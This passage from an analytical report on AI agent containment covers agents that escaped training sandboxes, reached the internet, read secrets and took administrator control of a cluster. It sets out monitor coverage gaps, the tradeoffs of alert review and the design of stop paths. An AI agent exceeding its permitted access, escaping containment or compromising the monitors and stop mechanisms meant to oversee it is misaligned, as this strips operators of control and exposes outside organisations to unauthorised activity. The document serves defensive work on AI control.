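In another failure in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the work that followed, including offline training environments and large-scale tests in which its strongest models tried to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results, in which the test agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used. It also says it found no way onto the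 internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing.

The word "trivially" doesn't rule out a difficult route, and a model that works for days may find one. Still, the result is useful because it covers containment and detection together. An undiscovered hole in a sandbox is much less dangerous if an agent can't use it unnoticed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company also added checks for agents trying to collaborate. It resumed training on 1 October.

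Outside evidence is more mixed. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise earlier in 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. OpenAI's claim of full coverage for internal tool use came later, so the estimate doesn't contradict it. An outside team should still repeat the measurement.

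OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Stored records let OpenAI notify those organisations, but too late to prevent the activity.

### 500 alerts a day

An after-the-fact monitor is only as fast as the people who read its alerts. Suppose a company's agents take 500,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

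500,000 × 0.001 = 500 false alerts a day.

Reviewing 500 false alerts a day at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts without a break, every day of the week. A company doesn't have to be large to have this many alerts. The agent in Airlock's tests took a step about every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, 49 agents working around the clock would produce that many, and 1,000 agents would produce around 10,000 a day.

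Slight understaffing soon makes a deadline for reviewing alerts impossible to meet. Three reviewers on duty at all hours can handle 432 alerts a day, which leaves 68 unread. By the end of the first day, a new alert would wait almost four hours for a reviewer, and the wait would grow by the same amount each day. If the agents pause whenever staff fail to rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they would then pause after almost every alert, or staff would start dismissing alerts unread.

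Reviewers can also easily miss real alerts among false ones. If five of the 500,000 actions are harmful and the monitor catches four of them, fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. A reviewer who has just dismissed 100 false alerts may spend less than ten minutes on the next one.

A second automated stage can reduce the load, as in OpenAI's system. If it correctly dismisses 90% of the false alerts, 50 remain, and people can review them in a little over eight hours. But each stage can also dismiss a real attack. If the first stage catches a share *c*₁ of harmful actions and the second correctly passes on a share *c*₂ of those, the whole system catches

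*c*₁ × *c*₂.

If each of two stages catches 90% of the harmful actions that reach it, together they catch 81%. An operator should therefore test the stages together, on cases where the testers know the right answer. OpenAI's August post gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a catch rate for its system, so outsiders can't estimate how many alerts its staff have to review.

Grouping alerts by session also helps. If the 500 alerts come from 50 sessions, a reviewer who reads each session once, for 20 minutes, can finish in about 17 hours. The reviewer would also be more likely to notice a series of attempts that look harmless individually.

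If inline monitoring required people to approve the same 500 actions in advance, the review would still take 83 hours, and 500 pieces of work would have to wait for it. This is another reason to hold only irreversible actions and to let fixed rules decide as many of them as possible.

### Who can stop an agent

Whoever receives the alert should be able to pause the agent without asking the team that runs it. That team has a deadline and may have good reasons to think the activity is normal. For example, ExploitGym's purpose made it easy to think so. Restarting the agent should require more authority than pausing it, because a mistaken restart can let an intrusion continue, while a mistaken pause usually means some lost work.

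OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies this principle by requiring staff to justify letting activity continue after the most severe alerts. Before the rule, the run on 27 June continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. If staff had treated the first alert as one of the most severe and counted the 30 minutes from its arrival, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read those secrets.

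Someone also has to be available to respond to alerts. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the intrusion began on a Saturday. OpenAI doesn't say whether the timing affected its response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond soon, and it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Only automatic shutdown is fast enough for some attacks, but using it for every alert in the example above would stop agents needlessly 500 times a day. If only the highest-severity alerts triggered a shutdown, and one false alert in 100 reached that level, there would be five needless shutdowns a day. A company might accept that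 for experimental models, but less readily for agents in the middle of changing a customer's database, where an abrupt stop can itself cause damage.

### A stop path outside the agent's reach

A mechanism for stopping an agent has to keep working after the agent has compromised the systems around it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. A command to shut down a sandbox, if sent through that cluster's management software, would have passed through systems the agents could control. The agents also read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but a monitor or stop command that relied on them would no longer have been trustworthy.

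A stop path should have its own network route and its own credentials, stored where no agent workload can read them. It should act on something outside the agent's virtual machine, such as the hypervisor, the network gateway or the power supply. A message telling the harness to exit is useful for an orderly pause, but a hostile agent may control the harness. The stop path must also accept only the commands it needs, because anyone who takes over a path that accepts general commands can do much more than stop agents.

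Pausing the virtual machine preserves its memory for investigators. Cutting its network access prevents new connections but may leave programs running inside. Neither step removes code that the agent has already started on another company's servers or cancels credentials it has copied elsewhere. The operator also needs a way to revoke those credentials at the same time, and a contact at each service the agent could reach.

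Stopping every copy of an agent also requires a complete list of where it runs. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, but it reported that shutting down all workloads using that family of research models took until 23 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task.

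A permission that expires can protect against a failure to deliver a stop command. The gateway outside the sandbox gives the agent network access for, say, 60 seconds at a time, and the monitor has to renew it. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection, the agent loses access within a minute, even if no one sends a stop command. However, any monitor outage longer than a minute interrupts every agent that depends on it. An operator could set the limit to ten minutes for routine work and a few seconds for agents that handle payments, and should regularly switch off the monitor to check that access ends.
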